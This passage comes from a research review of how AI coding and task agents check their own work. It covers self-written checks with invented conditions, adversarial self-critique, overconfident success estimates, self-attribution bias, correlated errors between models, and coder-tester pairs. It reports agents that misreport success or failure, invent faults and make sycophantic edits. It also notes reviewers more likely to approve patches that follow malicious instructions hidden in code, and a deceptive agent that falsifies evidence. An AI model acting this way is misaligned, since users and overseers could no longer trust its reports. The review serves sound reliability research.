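| Final state of a system, or the actions taken | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to code | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The high rejection rates for invalid solutions overstate how well the checks work, because many checks rejected every solution, valid or not. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine of the models, such checks caused 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections.

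In the terminal study by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, about 90% of correct candidates passed the agents' own checks. The studies used different tasks and methods, but part of the gap probably comes from who made the solution. An agent's own candidate tends to satisfy any unnecessary conditions in its check, because both came from the same reading of the task, while someone else's correct solution may not.

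GPT-6 Astra wrote a check for the task of fixing a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. To stop solutions from tampering with the tests, the agent made its check reject any change to certain files, including every file named `__init__.py`. This condition survived testing, even though nothing in the task forbade such changes and some of those files in Django contain ordinary program code.

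The agent tested its check with a correct fix that edited another file, `query.py`, and the check accepted it. The check also rejected an incorrect fix and an empty one. But all four valid hidden solutions edited an `__init__.py` file, and the check rejected them all without running them.

Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The agent confirms that its check accepts the solution it had in mind, but doesn't verify that the check's other conditions come from the task. Testing the check on more fixes to `query.py` wouldn't have exposed the problem. Testing it on more bad fixes wouldn't have either, because the check can reject a bad fix for the wrong reason.

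Other checks had similar gaps. In one task, an order contained three office items, including headphones. The check identified office items with a keyword list that left out headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions. In another task, the instructions gave a default value for a setting, so a solution could leave the setting out. The agent's own trial solutions always stated the value, and its check rejected solutions that relied on the default.

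Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checks to conditions that the task didn't contain. In eight, the agent had tested only solutions that met those conditions. In the other eight, the agent submitted the check even though none of its trial solutions had passed. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the even split isn't evidence of how common each kind is.

Higher reasoning effort didn't help GPT-6 Astra much. Its overall score, which adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in another. In the first harness, the agent used up its allowance of 20 trial executions on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at lower effort.

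An agent whose check repeats its misreading of the task will usually find nothing wrong with its own work. The check causes harm when the agent applies it to a correct result that it didn't expect, such as a refund that staff have already made or a colleague's valid fix. The agent may then try to fix something that was already right, or report a failure that didn't happen.

### Getting a second reading of the task

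The common remedies all try either to get another reading of the instruction or to show the first reading to someone who can correct it. Some have much stronger experimental support than others.

An agent can restate the requirements before it starts. Restating the task improved reasoning models' second attempts in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. It may help an agent notice conditions it would otherwise overlook, but an agent that misunderstands a word will probably repeat the misunderstanding in the restatement. In the refund example, restating helps if the customer sees the plan. The customer can catch the misreading in "I'll cancel the flight and issue $240 in travel credit" but not in "I'll cancel the flight and process the refund."

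The restatement should also be based on the instruction, not the finished work. In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, summarising the faulty code before writing tests gave the worst result.

Another remedy is to quote the relevant part of the instruction beside each check. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition to the instruction, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment, although they didn't test the idea. It should work well against invented conditions, such as the ban on `__init__.py` files in the Django task, because the agent would have found nothing in the instruction to quote.

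Matching each sentence of the instructions to a check that covers it should also expose omissions. In one of the forecasting tasks that Park describes, the instructions set a limit on the forecast's error. The agent checked that its file had 2,400 rows and no missing values, but never calculated the error. A list of requirements and their checks would have shown that the error limit had no check.

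Quoting the instruction is less useful when the agent misunderstands its words. An agent that thinks a travel credit counts as a refund can quote "Refund the $240" beside a check for a $240 travel credit and see no mismatch. The gain of only 1.9 points from adding the description to the code also suggests that seeing the instruction isn't enough. Requiring the model to match each condition to particular words may work better, but this would need testing.

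An agent can also test its check on other solutions the task permits. It changes something the instruction leaves open and sees whether the check still passes. In the Django task, it could have moved its fix to a different source file. With the refund, it could ask whether its check would accept $240 returned to the card. The check would reject that, and the agent would have to find a reason in the request for insisting on credit.

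Yin and colleagues also propose this method without measuring its effect. Their results show that a more permissive check can be just as strict about bad work. In a different harness, GPT-6 Astra wrote a check for the same Django task that protected the tests without banning changes to ordinary source files. It accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones. The agent had again tested its check only with changes to `query.py`, so the check succeeded because its rule was better, not because the agent had tested it on more varied changes.

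Asking the user is the most direct way to find out what they meant. One question about the card or travel credit would prevent the refund error. But the agent first has to notice that the request has two possible meanings, and an agent that has settled on one usually has no reason to ask. Asking too many questions also defeats the purpose of delegating the task, and some harnesses, including Terminus-2, don't allow any.

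An agent could attempt a task more than once and ask the user about it when the attempts disagree. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. If an agent had compared a faulty program with one chosen at random from the other 47, it would have had a 57% chance of picking one that never failed. The two programs would then have disagreed on every input that the faulty one got wrong. But those inputs were rare. An error that affects 419 inputs in a million appears about once in 2,400 random tests, which is why these programs had passed the initial 200. The agent would need to choose inputs that expose the disagreement, such as three points almost in a line.

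The remaining remedy, having someone else work out the expected result, has the best experimental support of the five, though the evidence also shows its limits. In the tests by Konstantinou and colleagues, just starting again from the description with the same model raised detection from 14% to 25%. Using a different model adds further independence, since groups of programs by different models achieved 44% of the possible gain from voting in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, compared with about a quarter for programs by a single model.

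Even so, a new reader has only the same instruction. If most readers would misunderstand it, as many of the agents did with the circles, a second model may well make the same mistake as the first. The expected result is more independent when it comes from something other than a reading of the request, such as the original $240 card charge, a published solution to an engineering problem, or an example the user worked out by hand.

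## Asking the agent to argue against its own result

An agent that rereads its work to confirm that it is right will usually conclude that it is. In adversarial self-critique, the same model must look for faults in the result before it judges whether the result is correct.

The two instructions lead the model to different evidence. Suppose the airline agent has refunded $240 to the wrong card. If it is told to confirm the refund, it will look for signs of success and find that the booking shows as cancelled, the amount is right, and the tool returned "refund processed". If it is told to assume that the refund is wrong and find out how, it has to think of ways a refund can fail, such as a wrong card or a duplicate payment, and look at a record that would reveal each one, so it is likely to check the card number. But an agent that thinks travel credit counts as a refund won't list credit among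 the possible failures, so the method probably works better on slips than on misunderstandings.

### Predicted and actual success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two instructions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks. After each attempt, a separate session of the same model estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed.

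Some estimates came before the work, based on the task and the existing code, and others came at three points during the work. Afterward, a standard reviewer saw the finished patch (the set of code changes) and estimated the probability that it was correct. An adversarial reviewer had to search for problems, such as unhandled edge cases, and report them before giving an estimate. Reviewers could read and search the files but couldn't run the code or its tests, so the study measures how well a model judges a patch by reading it.

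| | Actual success | Average estimate before the work | After, standard review | After, adversarial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The adversarial reviewers were less overconfident, but their estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high. Standard reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the patches that failed, while adversarial reviewers did so for 45%.

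Adversarial review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for standard review, and took 23 steps instead of 13. Some of the improvement may come from looking at more of the code. Instructing a standard reviewer to take 23 steps would have helped separate the effect of the longer review from that of the adversarial approach.

Seeing the finished patch could even mislead the reviewer. On a task to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser, the model initially put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in another program. After seeing the patch, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task difficult.

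Estimates made during the work were no better at warning of failure. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters, which is below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

### Lower confidence or better judgment

Calibration and discrimination both make an estimate useful. A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches actual results, so that about 70% of the patches it rates at 70% are correct. It discriminates well if it gives correct patches higher estimates than wrong ones.

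A reviewer can be well calibrated without being able to tell correct patches from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks, so a reviewer that gave every patch a 35% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated overall but no help in deciding which patches to use. A reviewer that gave every correct patch 95% and every wrong one 90% would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could separate the patches perfectly.

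Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration by grouping estimates of similar size and averaging the gap between the estimates and the actual success rate in each group (zero is best). They measured discrimination with AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Standard → adversarial review | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
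| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence for correct patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence for wrong patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models, but any reviewer that is far too confident becomes better calibrated if it lowers all its estimates. That is apparently all GPT-5.2-Codex did, since its confidence fell by almost the same amount for correct and wrong patches.

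Platt scaling also reduces calibration error, with less computation than adversarial review. It uses past tasks with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic probability. Applied to GPT's standard reviews, it reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from adversarial review. It doesn't improve discrimination, because it keeps the patches in the same order.

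For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for wrong patches than for correct ones, so the search for faults may have found real ones. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), but with only 22 correct patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude, the study could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

If an agent reports success only when its confidence is high enough, lowering its confidence equally across all results mostly reduces how many successes it reports, not the share of those reports that are false.

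### A field that search would fetch and then drop

One task shows what a search for faults can add. The task was to include an identifier called `id_project_runeberg` in the search results of Open Library, a book catalogue. The patch added one line to put the identifier on the list of fields a search fetches by default.

The standard reviewer noticed that the new line matched the way the code handled identifiers from other providers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that `get_doc`, which assembles each search result, didn't include the new field. A search would fetch the identifier and then leave it out of the result. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct, and the patch did fail.

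Both reviewers could have read `get_doc`. The standard reviewer's observation was accurate, but it only showed that the patch looked like the surrounding code.

The adversarial instruction doesn't always help the reviewer find the fault. In another example from the study, the standard reviewer gave a score of 92% to a patch for an error in a login service. The adversarial reviewer found only "minor concerns" and gave it 85%, but that patch also failed.

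### Letting the agent act on its own criticism

A more realistic estimate can make a report more honest, but ideally an agent would also fix the faults it finds. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Unlike the reviewers in the previous study, this agent could run tests and edit the code.

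After the agent submitted a patch, a new prompt told it to assume that the patch was wrong and to act as a "hostile, meticulous reviewer". It had to work out the correct result from the task description before looking at what its code returned, reject fixes that only hid the symptom, and test a long list of edge cases. The agent went through this audit up to three times.

With audits, the agent solved 184 tasks. With a single attempt and no audits, the same model solved 189 and used less than a quarter of the steps. The five-task difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. When the agent did make changes, it nearly always stayed in the same part of the program, so it rarely recovered if it had started in the wrong place.

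*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) reports a similar result for a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which criticised and revised its solutions to 105 programming problems without running anything. Its pass rate was 77% both with and without the critique.

Mohsin and colleagues had more success with a method that gave the agent a fact to respond to. The agent wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug, and the harness ran it twice, once with the patch and once without it. If the test passed both times, it had never triggered the bug, so passing was no evidence that the patch worked. As part of a search through up to eight candidate patches, this method solved 264 tasks. Much of the gain over 184 came from having more candidates to choose from, but the run without the patch also helped, since the total fell to 237 when the researchers removed only that run.

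### When the model finds faults that aren't there

An instruction to find faults can also lead a model to invent them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this with pairs of short programs, one correct and one faulty, and three prompts. One prompt called only for a verdict on whether the program met its requirement, another for a verdict and an explanation, and the longest for a verdict, then an explanation of any fault and a corrected program. The models ran no tests. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

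| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct programs rejected | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o: faulty programs accepted | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct programs rejected | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: faulty programs accepted | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

GPT-4o caught four more faulty programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. The longest prompt required the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led the model to a wrong verdict. Mentioning faults and fixes was apparently enough to make the model more likely to judge a program faulty.

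Jin and Chen also classified the reasons the study's five models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of cases, the model claimed an error in the logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task.

Similar mistakes occur with larger pieces of work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 reviewed real patches using an organised list of evidence that included possible omissions nobody had checked. It rejected 91% of the defective patches but also 86% of the acceptable ones, so a rejection was almost no evidence of a defect.

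Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms, at least with an ordinary review prompt. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models, which could run tests, on 35 correct and 55 wrong patches. The prompt let them reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Depending on the model and how much effort it put in, the reviewers rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones. The wrong patches were unusually hard to recognise because they had all passed the benchmark's tests.

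Most of the 27 false alarms described real defects. Language models classified 18 as defects that the project's official fix also has, 5 as defects outside the scope of the request, and only one as a defect that doesn't occur. A user might still want to hear about most of these, but an agent that treats them all as failures will keep working on things nobody requested.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the relevant defect and accepted the patch anyway. A more hostile prompt might turn some of these acceptances into rejections, though it would probably also cause more false alarms. Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable, since Shen and colleagues report that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the request may not have required the behaviour that made them count as wrong.

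False alarms do harm if the agent acts on them. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents received some mistaken complaints about working code. They made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of these complaints, depending on the model, and sometimes broke the code. When the agents first had to record which claims about their code they had tested, they made unnecessary edits after only 23% to 50%. With this step, one model completed 14 of 20 tasks, up from 11.

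Telling agents to stand firm was a poor substitute, because one model then left its code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports. Accurate criticism is worth heeding because it often leads to a fix. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), the agent fixed the defect in 89% of cases after a single message corrected the false claim behind it.

The complaints in these experiments came from outside the agent, and it may give its own criticism more or less weight. Either way, the agent can demand evidence, such as an input that makes the code fail, before it edits anything. Agreement among critics is not enough. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some told to refute the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. One practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

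### Critique in proof-writing systems

A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no program to run, so systems that write such proofs rely heavily on critique. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), one model does all the work:

1. It writes a proof and tries to improve it.
2. With a new prompt, it acts as a strict grader and checks every step, but may not repair anything. It sorts problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks a proper reason.
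3. It can then review this list and delete objections that are mistaken.
4. It revises the proof and returns to the grading step.

The system accepts a proof only after it passes grading five times. With each of three models, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models chose the best of 32 ordinary attempts, they earned 21% to 38% of the points. The system also gave the models much more time to work on each proof, so critique wasn't the only difference.

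Huang and Yang observed that the grader seldom missed a critical error but sometimes flagged a step that any mathematician would accept. They didn't measure how often it did this. As a rough comparison, *LeanSide* (2026), a checker that translates proofs into the formal language Lean, marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong and another 4 as incomplete.

Repeated grading makes false alarms more costly. If a grader wrongly objects to a correct proof with probability f, and its gradings are independent, the proof passes k gradings in a row with probability

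(1 − f)^k.

At f = 0.2, only 33% of correct proofs would pass all five gradings on the first try. A false alarm in this system leads to another revision rather than a final rejection, so most correct proofs could still eventually pass, but each extra revision takes time and could introduce an error.

DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to write and check proofs, uses a much stricter rule. In its most intensive mode, it keeps revising a proof until it passes all 64 checks. Even with f = 0.01, a correct proof would pass only 53% of the time, and with f = 0.05 less than 4%. Requiring so many passes is practical only if false alarms are very rare.

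Shao and colleagues found that when an earlier version of their model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained checker could easily find flaws. But the checker could correctly give a bad proof a low score and still cite faults that weren't there, which could lead the proof's author to repair the wrong step. The researchers therefore trained another model to judge whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score. Training the checker with these judgments raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by that same model, while its scores stayed equally accurate.

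Mathematicians graded the finished model's best proofs and found that it had fully solved five of the six Olympiad problems and 11 of the 12 problems on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real faults in its own proof, so it could have reported the failure honestly.

When a model filters out false alarms, it may also dismiss valid objections. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) limits this risk by having a checker work on a rewritten version of the proof and letting a second step dismiss an objection only if it can quote the passage in the original that supplies the missing reasoning.

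Research problems may have no official solution or panel of graders to show whether a result is correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) used one AI system to attack proofs in economic theory written with another. It reports that the attacking system raised false alarms over differing conventions and demanded needless generality. The paper treats surviving these attacks as evidence that a proof is correct, not a guarantee, because both systems could accept the same flawed lemma.

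## Giving the check to a separate agent

An agent that argues against its own result still decides whether the argument succeeded. Giving that decision to a separate agent removes some sources of error, depending on how separate the two agents are. The checker can be a different model or the same model in a new conversation. It can read the source code or only run the program, and it may write its own tests. It can advise the first agent or make the final decision itself.

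| Design choice | Source of error it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new conversation | Leniency towards the model's own action, and the reasoning that led to the error | Gaps in the model's knowledge and its usual way of reading such a task |
| Different model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most models make |
| Program's behaviour only | Expectations copied from the code | Faults that don't affect the outputs tested |
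| Source code as well | Special cases and broken rules that the tests don't reach | Approval of code because it looks plausible |
| Power to run new tests | Wrong beliefs about what the program does | Wrong expected values and untested inputs |
| Power to approve | Ignored criticism and edits made after the check | The checker's own false passes |

### The same model in a new conversation

Coding agents often review a change in the same conversation where they made it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the review more lenient. Ten models rated code patches and other actions that appeared in the same response as the rating, in the model's previous turn, or in a new conversation where the user presented them.

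When models rated their own fixes for SWE-bench problems in a new conversation, the ratings separated correct patches from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same response. In both cases, the models mainly raised their ratings of wrong patches. In one test, reviewing its own earlier turn made a model five times as likely to approve patches that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

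Telling the model who had written a patch barely changed its ratings, and more reasoning didn't consistently improve them. The bias came from the patch appearing in the model's own turn, so moving the patch to a new conversation avoids it. The bias mostly disappeared when the patches came from another model, so a team could easily miss it. A reviewer that does well on a fixed set of other models' mistakes may do worse on its own mistakes.

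In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, reviewers in separate sessions scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on longer and harder tasks, so the 0.99 isn't typical of code review. A new conversation can remove a bias, but it doesn't help a model recognise a fault it would miss anyway.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The last column gives F1, which combines the two measures before it into one score.

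| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review in the original session. Song first reported an advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records might not have been real model output. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the errors.

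The planted errors may partly explain why the two studies differ. The model hadn't made these errors, so the original session contained no reasoning in favour of them. When a model makes a real mistake, the conversation usually includes the reasoning that led to it, and a new session does not.

A reviewer that receives the whole conversation also sees the first agent's argument for its solution. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, a 2026 study of guided review, Claude solved 33 of 44 selected SWE-bench Verified tasks without a review, 32 after an ordinary review, and 33 after a review that followed written guidance. Both reviewers received the original messages along with the patch.

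### Hiding the request from the checker

Even in a new conversation, a reviewer that sees the request and the patch together may read the patch as an answer to the request. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, tried to prevent this by hiding the request during part of the check. The same model does every step:

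1. From the request and the agent's log, but not the patch, it reconstructs the reasoning behind the intended fix.
2. From the patch and a version of the log without the request, it describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. It compares this description with the real request and labels the two "same", "partial" or "different".
4. If they differ, or if the patch doesn't carry out the intended fix, the agent receives a plan for revising it.

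Suppose the airline agent has misread "refund" as travel credit. A checker that sees only the changed records might describe the request as "cancel the flight and issue $240 in travel credit". Comparing this description with the customer's words shows the difference, although the model could still decide that the two mean the same thing.

| Tasks solved | Agent alone | With ordinary self-review | With reconstruction |
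|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 281 of 500 | 274 | 316 |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 379 of 500 | 370 | 397 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 45 of 120 | 64 | 68 |
| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | 75 of 120 | 77 | 84 |

Reconstruction did better than ordinary self-review in all four comparisons while using a similar amount of computation. But for GPT-5 mini in OpenHands, ordinary self-review produced most of the same gain, and Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

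Hiding the request also explains only part of the improvement. On 120 tasks with GPT-5 mini, the agent alone solved 60. It solved 68 when given either the forward reconstruction, which uses the request, or the backward one, which doesn't. With both, it solved 73.

### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

Using a different model as the reviewer helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42%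 of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So pairing two leading models from rival developers may provide less independence than it seems.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a reviewer answers the question itself and approves the first model's answer if the two match. Let

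- s be the share of the first model's wrong answers where the reviewer is also wrong;
- g be how often two wrong answers are the same.

The reviewer then approves a fraction s × g of the wrong answers. With four options and independent errors, a reviewer that is right 80% of the time would approve about 7% of them (0.2 × 1/3). Suppose instead that the reviewer also fails on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong (an invented figure), and that g is 0.6, as on the first leaderboard. It would then approve 30% of the wrong answers.

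Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. The judge overestimated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. A cheap, weak reviewer may therefore reject good work by a stronger agent.

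Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

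High confidence from both agents may not show that a shared answer is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When the models gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it with high confidence, though the sample was small.

Some combinations of models are better than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose them without an answer key. They took 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, as a zip program does with files. Two responses that compress much better together than apart share a lot of structure. After adjusting for length and character frequencies, they used the result to measure how similarly two models produce text.

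Less similar models shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. Differences in the meaning of the responses gave no extra protection once model similarity was held fixed.

These studies use short answers, and two agents are less likely to write exactly the same wrong program than to pick the same wrong option. But a checker that shares the assumption behind an error can miss it, even if it wouldn't have written the same program. In the missile-interceptor experiment, many agents shared such an assumption and chose the wrong circle.

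### What the checker can see and do

A checker that reads the code may base its idea of what the program should do on that code, as the models did when Konstantinou and colleagues showed them faulty programs. Giving the checker only a program to run avoids this, but then it can't check anything that doesn't show in the outputs. Suppose the online shop wants all discount rates kept in a settings file. An agent that types 10% directly into the price function breaks this rule, but every price is still right, so the checker would miss it.

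These failures are common in projects with such rules. *SWE-Gate* (2026) took constraints from real code reviews in 75 Python projects and checked agents' repairs against them. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke a constraint. The benchmark tested the constraints separately, so a checker that only runs code could find some of these violations if it were given the rules.

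Whether the checker should run anything depends partly on how much effort that takes. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that running code ties the verdict to the real project, but it can require separate preparation for each task, and the tests may not distinguish good patches from bad ones. Reading the patch takes less effort but is less reliable, because a reviewer can respond to style. Transcripts can mislead a checker in a similar way. The judges that Advani tested on AppWorld took long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success.

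The remaining choice is which agent can declare the work finished. If the checker only advises, the first agent can ignore it or change the code afterwards. Of the 15 untested last-minute edits that Hamdi and colleagues found, 14 were in SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the latest piece of code had run without crashing but didn't check whether that was the code being submitted. A checker that alone can submit the work can prevent this by approving only the version it tested, but then nobody catches the checker's own mistakes.

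### An experiment with a coder and a tester

After finding these weaknesses, Hamdi and colleagues divided the work between two agents. They used Claude Fable 5.1, the best of their 15 models at writing code, and GPT-6 Astra, the best at writing tests. They tried each model in each role, with five attempts at each of the 17 finite element tasks.

Both agents received the specification, but they had separate conversations. The coder could run its program up to three times before passing a version to the tester. The tester could run the compiled version but couldn't see the source code. It wrote its tests from the specification and kept them for later versions, although it could change or delete them. The coder received written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester could submit the program, and only when all its current tests passed.

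In one run, Fable's first program for modeling how a rubber-like material stretches agreed with a known solution to about eleven decimal places. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation, which reduced the failures to 4. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved by that amount too, but didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the researchers' own checks.

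Hamdi and colleagues used the five attempts at each task to estimate their main measure, the chance that three attempts would all succeed. A task with four successes scores 40%, because only 4 of the 10 possible groups of three attempts contain no failure.

| | One attempt succeeds | All three succeed | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, single response | 82.4% | 68.8% | 93.5% |
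| Fable alone, single response | 87.1% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% | 97.6% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% | 91.8% |

With Fable as its tester, Astra produced 79 correct programs in 85 attempts, compared with 70 alone. Fable improved only from 74 to 75 with Astra as its tester, although a larger share of its successes came from tasks it solved every time. So pairing the best coder, Fable, with the best test writer, Astra, did slightly worse than the reverse. The difference is only four programs, but it doesn't support choosing roles by the models' separate scores.

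The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from having a separate tester. The models working alone gave one response without running anything, whereas each pair could run code, revise it repeatedly and use up to two million tokens. Running and revising code can help a lot without a second agent. In SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5's chance of succeeding three times rose from 65.9% to 77.1%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's hardly changed. Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, and they call for a comparison with equal computation.

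*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, gives some reason to expect that such a comparison would shrink the gain. It reports that multi-agent systems often perform only slightly better than a single agent, and it lists wrong acceptance criteria among the recurring problems.

The tester eventually approved a program in all 170 runs, and 16 of those programs (9%) were wrong. Fifteen of the wrong programs came from two tasks. One task asked for the formulas that describe a triangular plate element, and the other asked for a plate calculation that depends on those formulas. In the two versions of the plate calculation that supplied the formulas, all 20 submissions were correct.

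Both models had written good tests for these formulas when the prompt specified what to cover. As testers, they could run the program as often as their budget allowed, but running it didn't show them what the right numbers were.

### New evidence or a new reader

A common reply to the worry about shared errors is that new evidence matters more than a new reader. If a tester orders ten mugs and sees a price of $30 instead of the $27 it expected, it matters little whether the tester and the coder had the same training.

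Several findings support this. In the run with the rubber-like material, Astra found the faults by trying new loads and shapes. Song's reviewers, who ran nothing, missed most errors in every arrangement. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of agents that had to combine separate pieces of evidence, one of which a deceptive agent had falsified. Adding observers without evidence of their own made the groups less certain and less likely to agree on the false answer, but it didn't lead them to the right one.

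Other results show that a new reader can help without any new information. Khullar and colleagues changed only where the patch appeared, and the same model became better at recognising wrong patches. Li and colleagues got their gains from a check that ran no tests, although the agent could run code when it revised the patch. Konstantinou and colleagues got better tests from the same model just by starting a new conversation with only the task description.

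The tester also has to compare new evidence with a correct expectation. In the failed plate tasks, the testers had the program's actual output but accepted wrong values. A tester that thinks the shop's discount begins at eleven items will run the faulty program, see $30 for ten mugs, and approve it.

So the reply seems right about slips, because running the program can expose them no matter who reads the result. To catch a misreading of the request, the checker first needs a different expectation of the result. That expectation can come from a reader who understands the request differently or, more safely, from a source outside both agents.

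Gains in practice usually mix these effects. According to Osmani, a separate grader with a rubric raised task success by up to 10 points in Anthropic's internal tests of structured file generation, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This is the company's own figure, and it is the best result rather than the average. The comparison was with an ordinary prompting loop, so the rubric may have contributed as much as the separate grader. The figure also measures task success, not how often the agent's final report was true.

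### When a main agent relays a subagent's claims

A second agent can also make a report less reliable, because the main agent may repeat the second agent's claims to the user as established facts.

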